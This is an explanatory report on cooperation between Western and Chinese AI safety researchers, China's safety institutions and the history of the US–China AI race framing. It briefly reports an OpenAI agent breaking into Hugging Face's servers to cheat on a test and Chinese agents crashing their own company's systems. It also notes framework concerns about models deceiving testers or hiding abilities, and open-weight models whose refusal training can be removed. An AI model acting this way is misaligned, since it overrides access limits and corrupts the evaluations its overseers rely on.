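# Cooperation between Western and Chinese researchers on AI safety, and the framing of AI governance as a US–China contest

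## Why AI safety researchers in the West and China need each other

AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. These concerns are greatest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models.

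The United States and China are rivals in AI. Washington uses export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that the White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". AI safety researchers in North America and Europe still have practical reasons to work with their counterparts in China, who have their own reasons to cooperate.

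### Why precautions in one country do not suffice

Most American frontier models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers send it requests. Chinese developers publish most of their best models as open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), run them on their own computers and alter them. This matters for safety because most protections depend on controlling access. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses those options once it releases the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The paper also reports that users can often undo the main protection built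 into the model, its training to refuse harmful requests.

An attacker in any country can therefore use a model from Beijing against a target in any other, whatever safeguards American developers have built into their own products. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined one such model, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test measured only compliance and detail, not whether the answers would have helped anyone. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Kimi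 K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

So an American company's refusal to help with a cyberattack or a pathogen protects people only until a comparable model without that restriction is available. One-sided precautions delay the danger by months, which has some value. AISI treats the delay as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

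AI accidents can cross borders through ordinary commerce, because a company that uses a foreign model also takes on any faults that nobody caught in training. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 when it moved most of its work to a model from MiniMax, a Shanghai company.

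The danger can also start on the American side. AI agents are systems that pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026, the public learned that one such agent, an OpenAI model, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies reacted by signing a petition that asked the US government to help "pace" the industry. An agent that can get into another company's servers can get into servers in another country, so people in China have as much at stake in how American laboratories contain their agents as Americans have in Chinese releases.

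### Who builds frontier models, and how far apart they are

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. In China, large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok) build frontier models, as do start-ups such as DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. Estimates of the gap between the American and Chinese developers range from almost nothing to nine months, largely because they measure different things.

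The smallest well-known figure for the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) puts the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026. It uses ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points. The percentage means little because Arena's ratings, like those of chess players, have no natural zero. By the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above 1,300 and the best Chinese model below 1,000, so voters would have preferred GPT-4's answer at least 85 times in 100. The gap has narrowed, but it only measures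 which answers people prefer in a chat window, and Stanford HAI warns that a high Arena rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

AISI's 2026 estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty, then tested them in simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best American models from four months earlier. In the networks it got as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI regards that as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The estimate also works as a comparison of China with the United States only because the best open models are Chinese, and the match is imperfect because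 some Chinese models are closed. Alibaba, for example, has not released the weights of its large Qwen 4 model.

The research organisation Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, is the better guide to general ability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI's result is consistent with this, as it judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, roughly equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

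Reports from the autumn of 2026 disagree about the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Later in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of the weight falls on tests whose questions or answers developers cannot see in advance. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open model then rose from 3 points to 12. Some of the earlier closeness probably came from models that had practised on public questions, but the new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, at which Chinese models may be weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a wider gap, with Anthropic's Claude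 Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, and suggests that tighter chip rules could extend the lag to nine months, though that figure is a guess about the future. Overall, the evidence suggests a lag of about half a year, perhaps somewhat more by the end of October 2026.

A US lead of half a year over China is short enough to alarm people who want the United States to win. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Someone who believes that could easily see time spent on joint safety work as helping China.

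ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a more careful case that America could manage without China. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories are estimated to recover about half of that lead through distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. The essay argues that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to learn from and would slow too, so Washington could regulate without an agreement with China. It concedes that evidence on distillation is scarce. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that America would stay ahead. A Chinese developer would still reach each dangerous ability some months after the Americans,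 and whether it then tested for the danger and guarded against it would depend on people in China who knew how and whom the developer trusted. Those people would benefit from the experience of American colleagues who had seen the same behaviour half a year earlier.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Western and Chinese researchers need to know that they are talking about the same thing, and differences in vocabulary can make this difficult. English distinguishes safety, the prevention of harm in general, from security, which usually implies an enemy. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes. Translators have to choose one English word or use both, as the newsletter ChinAI does with "Safety/Security". The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, which is backed by the Chinese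 government, uses "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle.

Chinese and Western readers can understand the same AI safety pledge differently. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed *anquan* commitments that included a testing system for their models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on catastrophic risk. Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project (2025), objected that Chinese regulators use the same word for something else. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls what AI services may launch there, released standards that also concern *anquan*. They require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values",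 such as "undermining national unity". Sample questions circulated with the standards include talk of Taiwan's democratisation as an example. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the standards. A company could therefore keep its promise, as a Chinese regulator understands it, by making its chatbot refuse to discuss Taiwan, while a reader in London believed the company had promised to guard against AI that escapes control.

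Colville infers what the companies meant by the pledge from who helped to write the standards. That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and other Chinese documents use *anquan* in a sense much closer to the Western one. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open models in the second version of the governance framework, from September 2025. By contrast, the newsletter AI Safety in China describes the country's first national standards on AI security as addressing present harms and not frontier risks. In any one text, *anquan* may refer to censorship, hacking, catastrophe or all three. Researchers can avoid most of the confusion by naming the particular danger, such as an agent that copies itself to other machines.

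### Governments, companies and researchers

"The US and China" can mean the two countries' governments, companies or researchers. Governments negotiate rules and restrictions, and hold summits, as they did in 2026. Companies sell competing products and guard their methods; Anthropic has publicly accused several Chinese developers of distilling its models on a large scale. Researchers in universities, non-profit organisations and AI laboratories publish papers, check one another's results and train students. The main subject here is contact between researchers. Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track I, talks that include both officials and private experts Track 1.5, and talks among private experts alone Track II.

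These groups do not change their positions together. In July 2026, the month of the employees' petition, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in a cable to promote American AI products abroad, and President Xi Jinping launched a new AI cooperation body in Shanghai with 29 founding states, none of them a major Western democracy. El Financiero reports that by October, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some form of slowdown, while neither government seemed willing. Scientists are probably still talking after a tense summit, and a friendly scientific meeting probably does not mean that governments are about to agree.

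Research and government overlap, particularly in China. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that serves as the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad, gives a platform to Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). People like them can take technical findings to decision-makers, but Western scientists who talk with them also have to assume that the conversation may reach the Chinese state. Chinese scientists who talk with AISI or CAISI face the same risk, because both are government bodies.

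All this contact takes place under the race frame, the description of AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, said in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that influential voices had combined this description with the claim that China does not care about AI risk or is unlikely to act on it. Anyone who accepts both will see a Chinese colleague in AI safety as irrelevant at best and a channel to a competitor at worst. This raises the questions of how the race frame affects contact between researchers and which ways of building that contact work.

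## The AI safety community in China and how it was built

Most people who work on AI safety in China are university scientists, staff of state-backed laboratories, or policy scholars with good government connections. A few work for independent organisations, of which Concordia AI is the best known abroad. The community grew quickly between 2023 and 2026, but it has little money of its own and limited influence over the companies that build frontier models.

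### Senior scientists and their institutes

Chinese technical experts have worried about catastrophic AI risk since at least the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, computer scientists at Peking University, were early to publish such worries, co-writing a 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and technical ways to counter them. That same year, an advisory body of the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, issued ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times.

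Andrew Yao has the highest scientific standing of the group. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing, and graduates of his undergraduate programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing go on to leading AI start-ups. He helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western scientists meet, and he gives the same warnings about AI at home as he does there. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

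Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on AI safety, AI ethics and brain-inspired AI. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which acts for the city of Beijing, not the whole country, and appears to test Chinese models. Fu Ying, a former diplomat, led work on a set of AI principles in 2019. She and Xue each head a centre at Tsinghua. Xue's, the Institute for AI International Governance, advises on Chinese AI rules and holds conferences where foreign and Chinese experts discuss frontier risks.

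The largest institutions working on AI safety in China are state-backed, and none of them works mainly on safety. ChinaTalk's essay *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026) points out that safety therefore competes with their other goals for money and staff. The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) trains its own models. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme but also develops the InternLM models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, runs safety assessments that companies can register for, as ChinAI reports. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) judged that all three organisations already did the main jobs of a foreign AI safety institute: research and testing, standards, and international cooperation.

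Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he urged members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to accept each other's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. One of his vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, so Western scientists can't treat the group as purely academic.

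Concordia AI mainly works to connect people. Brian Tse founded and runs it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. It publishes a regular report on AI safety in China and an English newsletter, and runs a public website in Chinese and English that compares 47 frontier models on ability and safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that the site ranks OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the safest and Chinese models below most American ones, so a Beijing organisation can evidently publish results unflattering to Chinese companies. The same source reports that tests by FAR.AI, an American research group, give the same order.

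### How CnAISDA was formed and what it can do

In November 2023 China attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Some of the Chinese scientists wanted one for China too, and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024, in response to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based scientist who campaigns on AI risk. A month later the Communist Party's leadership listed an AI safety supervision system among its goals. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some claimed the title on websites they put up. The contest ended in February 2025, when CnAISDA launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

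The government avoided choosing between competing institutions by making CnAISDA a network. Its members include Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists Zeng's employer, the Institute of Automation, as a member, but not his Beijing institute. A more surprising member is a centre under the industry ministry that coordinates trade associations, including the one for semiconductors. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

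CnAISDA can represent Chinese institutions abroad, host meetings and give foreign institutes a single point of contact. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, in July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. It does not test models and has shown few signs of taking on a role in regulating Chinese developers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it an engagement platform and contrasts it with the supervision system the Party had announced. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year. In October 2026 ChinaTalk similarly described it as a network of people employed by other institutions.

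Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to join international discussions, and less out of deep concern about catastrophe. The design is consistent with that conclusion. In 2025 the website existed only in English, and the English name puts "safety" before "development" while the Chinese name reverses them. CnAISDA also lacked the staff and powers it would have needed to restrain Chinese developers. But a cheap network would be a natural first step for worried officials too, so the design doesn't establish what they believed. The scientists' concern is easier to establish, because several had publicly warned of catastrophe before CnAISDA existed.

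If the Chinese government mainly wants a place in international discussions of AI, that still helps Western researchers, because it gives Beijing a reason to let its scientists keep talking to foreigners. That reason would weaken if foreign institutes stopped inviting them.

### How large the field is

The best measure of the field is Concordia's count of technical papers on frontier AI safety from Chinese institutions. Concordia's spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. In the 2025 edition, the monthly count rose from 11 to 26 over one year, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. The earlier figure of 15 doesn't match the later starting figure of 11, probably because the editions covered different months or applied different criteria. In the 2026 edition, the count rose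 from about 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

Comparisons within a single edition show that output more than doubled in the year to mid-2025, then rose by more than half in the next ten months. These comparisons are safer than the near-quadrupling from 15 to 57, which compares a six-month average with a single month that one conference deadline could inflate.

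Chinese research topics have also moved closer to Western ones. The 2024 report listed work on removing dangerous knowledge from models, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on tests for "power-seeking". By 2025 Chinese groups were also studying how to control systems more capable than people, how to detect deception by models, and how to trace what happens inside them. A Western researcher in any of these areas could now find a Chinese colleague working on the same technical problem.

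Growth in the number of research groups is less certain. Concordia named 11 key groups in 2024 and 28 in 2026, of which 20 were at universities. According to a ZDNet Korea headline, the number had already tripled by 2025, which would mean about 33. Either Concordia tightened its criteria or the number of important groups stopped rising while those groups published more. Shanghai AI Laboratory alone co-authored about a tenth of the papers.

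These figures count publications and don't measure the quality of the papers or how many people work on safety full time. Concordia exists partly to build the field, so it has some interest in showing growth. But the increase is too large to be explained only by what counts as a safety paper.

### What companies have promised and carried out

Chinese companies have signed two sets of safety commitments. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers from several countries pledged to publish safety frameworks stating the level of risk at which they would take protective action. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, but 01.AI and MiniMax had joined by February 2025. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed a separate Chinese pledge to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and protect data better.

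There is little public evidence that they have kept these promises. Concordia's 2025 report covered 13 leading Chinese developers. Nine had published technical reports on their models, but only three had given specific safety results, and none had published results on chemical and biological weapons or loss of control.

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a larger count from 2026, in which the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies are probably less careless than this percentage suggests, because the 857 releases must include many minor versions and developers may test in private. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.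 Its more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of the gravest dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Chinese regulators don't require such tests. The latest version of TC260's governance framework lists dangers such as models deceiving testers or hiding their abilities, but SemiAnalysis found that the framework places no binding requirements on developers of more capable models.

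Chinese companies showed signs of change in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had created a safety department, and that Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Outsiders can't easily check how well these practical measures work. Colville found in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies' technical papers report some misbehaviour by AI agents, including agents that crashed their own company's systems. But he also found that Z.ai had removed a public list of software flaws that its model had discovered, and that it now says state databases will publish future findings. This suggests that a company that wants to be open about safety may still need the government's consent.

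### Tse's 2019 proposals

Tse, then affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, had described much of this programme in a 2019 talk, before most of these institutions existed. He divided the dangers of AI into accidents, misuse and racing, and suggested ways for China and the West to cooperate on each.

To prevent accidents, he wanted Chinese researchers to attend safety workshops at the major AI conferences, and he wanted laboratories to adopt common safety tests. He also proposed international technical standards and suggested that good practice be discussed in industry groups such as the Partnership on AI, which the Chinese company Baidu had joined. To prevent misuse, he proposed shared rules on when to withhold research from publication. To reduce racing, he suggested that laboratories in different countries do safety research together. His most ambitious idea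 was for leading developers to adopt a promise from OpenAI's charter. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead.

Tse was most successful where Chinese institutions could act alone. Chinese scientists built safety tests, including SALAD-Bench, which checks whether a language model will help with weapons, hacking or psychological manipulation. Asked about the Communist Party's role, Tse said a university such as Tsinghua could hold a safety conference with government support, and such events are now regular. The result on standards is mixed. TC260 writes Chinese standards, but Zhou's idea of mutual recognition is still only a suggestion.

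The proposals that depended on trust between competitors have done worse. Most of the best Chinese models are still open, so a shared rule on withholding dangerous work is far off, although Z.ai's staged release is a step towards one. No company appears to have copied the promise to stop and help a rival. Someone who thinks the contest is real would have predicted this, and it suggests that field-building inside China can succeed even when cooperation between companies fails.

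### Methods of field-building

Field-building means creating a research community through teaching, translation, funding, events and jobs. Translation is the cheapest of these methods. Tse said in 2019 that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking's warnings and the Asilomar principles, a Western-led set of guidelines for AI, had all influenced Chinese thinkers. A translated book can persuade students that a problem exists, but they still need supervisors and salaries to work on it. Translations into English, such as those in Concordia's newsletter and ChinAI, let Western readers check the claim that nobody in China cares about AI risk.

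Courses and fellowships can bring people into the field, but China has few jobs for them. ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino met talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full time, but their only options were poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of posts. He concludes that in China the subject is "more of a hobby". More introductory courses would add applicants but not jobs. Doctoral places in established university groups look more promising, because a student who fails to find a safety job still leaves with a degree that other employers recognise.

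Safety forums at Chinese conferences have the clearest record. The 2024 panel at BAAI's conference let Chinese scientists publicly support a national institute eight months before one appeared, though there were also other pressures to create one. Concordia has held its own forum at the World AI Conference, and the forum's 2026 speakers included Xue, Zhou and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who led the International AI Safety Report. The central government backs the conference, which probably makes it easier for cautious officials and company employees to attend than a private meeting with foreigners. However, a company can send a speaker to a forum without changing any of its practices.

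Money for technical work is the hardest kind of support for foreigners to provide. A 2016 Chinese law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. For a temporary project, the money has to pass through the partner's bank account. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese non-profits got 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the law and the same share from Chinese sources a few years later.

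Chinese donors have not filled the funding gap in AI safety. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States, and companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, mostly to established causes such as health and education. Charity law discourages donors from setting their own agenda, and a 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership. Corvino estimates that Western donors give AI safety $250 million to $600 million a year, while independent groups in China have "basically no money". The shortage of jobs supports Corvino's view, but EconoTimes cautions that nobody has measured how much those groups receive, so the size of the gap is a guess.

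The remaining method is to support people who know both communities well. They can tell a Western laboratory which Chinese group works on its problem, and explain to that group why the question is asked in good faith. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief staff. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng helped write the International AI Safety Report, and Zeng served on its expert advisory panel. This method costs little, but it depends on a few people who can travel and whom both sides trust.

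### Whether the sceptics of 2023 were right

In 2023, sceptics inside China argued that more than five years of field-building had failed to create a field. They said that Chinese forums on AI safety consisted mostly of expatriates repeating Western ideas in English, that the only significant organisation, Concordia, did only field-building, and that the only group doing technical work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) was funded by its founder's savings. They expected the situation to be the same five years later.

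Concordia's counts contradict that forecast. Within about a year of the sceptics' assessment, Chinese institutions were producing 11 to 15 relevant papers a month. Such research takes time to set up, which casts doubt on the sceptics' description as well. They had probably looked at activists and online forums, while the research was growing in university departments and state laboratories whose members had no link to those circles. They were right about independent organisations, which remain few and poorly funded.

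They also complained that hardly anyone could move between the Western safety community and Chinese technical circles. That has improved since 2023, but the same few names still appear on panels, reports and delegations. If Concordia closed or its staff could no longer get visas, Western researchers would lose much of their access to the Chinese groups.

Western advocates often present AI safety as a way to do good for humanity, and many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to help others. The sceptics also argued that talk of changing the world strikes many Chinese people as childish, and that interesting, well-paid work would attract more of them. Other Chinese participants in the debate replied that plenty of young people they knew did care about altruistic causes.

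Nobody has tested the two appeals against each other, but the field's growth mostly fits the sceptics' advice, since it took place in institutions that offer salaries, degrees and official standing. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* also describes a commercial market in which firms help developers get on the government's list of approved AI products, which includes more than 6,000 companies. Those jobs pay, though a firm hired to win approval has little reason to study dangers that regulators don't ask about. Yao and Zeng, who both speak openly about the fate of humanity, are a counterexample. Moral arguments evidently persuade some senior scientists, even if they are a poor way to recruit engineers.

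### Local scientists and foreign advocates as messengers

Chinese scientists are better placed than foreign advocates to change Chinese policy. Academics are one of the main channels through which ideas reach China's leaders, and people such as Xue and Fu already have access to officials. Foreign advocates have to overcome the suspicion that safety is a way to hold China back. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that China takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A Chinese scientist can argue for tests and safeguards without seeming to blame China's progress.

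Foreigners have still had a large influence. The British and American institutes gave Chinese scientists a model, and Britain's controversial decision to invite China to Bletchley brought Chinese experts into the discussion. Foreign researchers were most useful when they supplied evidence or an example and let Chinese colleagues decide what to do with it. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan expects the most important safety measures to be the ones each country takes at home. He thinks contact is valuable because it lets the countries warn each other about new risks and share methods such as testing.

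One drawback of relying on local messengers is that they adapt the message. When Fu announced CnAISDA in a newspaper article, she called for cooperation on catastrophic risks but also defended open models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find, a position that suits Chinese developers. Chinese messengers can also fail to persuade. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a large state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report on AI safety that advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. Many Western officials would say the same, and new technical evidence is more likely to persuade either group than a better choice of speaker.

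## How AI governance came to be described as a race between two countries

People who describe AI as a race between the United States and China usually make three separate claims. They say that the two countries compete in AI, that the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals for good), and that China's government is trying to gain one. Each claim needs its own evidence. A Chinese model that nearly matches an American one shows that Chinese companies compete well, but not that a lead could become permanent or that Chinese leaders want one that is.

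Almost nobody disputes that the two countries compete. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls China the main American competitor and attributes this to state industrial policy, strong technology companies, a large scientific workforce and a vast home market. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Critics of the race frame also agree that there is a rivalry. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that competition between the two countries is inevitable for now.

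The United States and China compete in several areas of AI, and the leader varies by area. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the contest into applications, models and computing power, and puts the United States far ahead in computing power. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) puts the United States ahead in commercial software and AI agents, and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots.

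### From China's 2017 plan to the 2025 Action Plan

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, traces American fears of losing to China to that plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned them that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* headline from the same year.

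The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former head of Google, Eric Schmidt, turned this worry into policy recommendations. Many of its members came from the technology industry. In 2021 it warned that the United States was not prepared for China's progress. It recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and build closer ties with AI companies, and that the government tighten export controls on chipmaking machines.

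In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, describes how officials had moved over the previous two years from a general worry that somebody might misuse advanced AI to a worry that China in particular, as an authoritarian state, might misuse it or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The controls came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they were not a reaction to the public excitement it caused.

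ChatGPT made it more believable that one country could win the race. Liu reports that the idea became popular in Washington that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. In January 2025 Axios reported that President Biden's senior officials had privately judged every move in AI by whether it kept China from getting ahead.

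President Trump kept the word "race" but changed what winning meant. The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This argument no longer depended on AGI, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, winning meant that the world would run on American rather than Chinese chips and software.

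This change reversed the case for chip controls. Selling chips to a rival is reckless if the first country to reach AGI dominates for good, but if the winner is the country with the most customers, refusing to sell is a mistake, as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued. Sacks added that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that Washington has since let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race. The language has been more consistent than the policy, with Trump still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

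### Who promoted the race frame, and for which policies

*When the Chips Are Down*, which Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Liu and Coleman Snell completed in April 2026, is the most direct study of who promotes the race framing. They trace how technology companies and investors have talked about China over time and match what they said to the policies they wanted. Liu based her Transformer article on the study. Her article draws on advertisements, testimony to Congress, lobbying papers, records of contracts and donations, and interviews with China specialists.

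Defence suppliers used the argument that the United States was in a race with China to win government spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, a software company whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

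Other companies used the race argument against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that asked Californians to lobby against the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later a group with money from Meta ran advertisements about the race, and the group's chief executive argued that separate state laws would let China surge ahead. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) found that lobbyists used the same argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

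OpenAI has invoked competition with China for nearly its whole existence. According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that Google's submission also described a global competition that government policy would decide.

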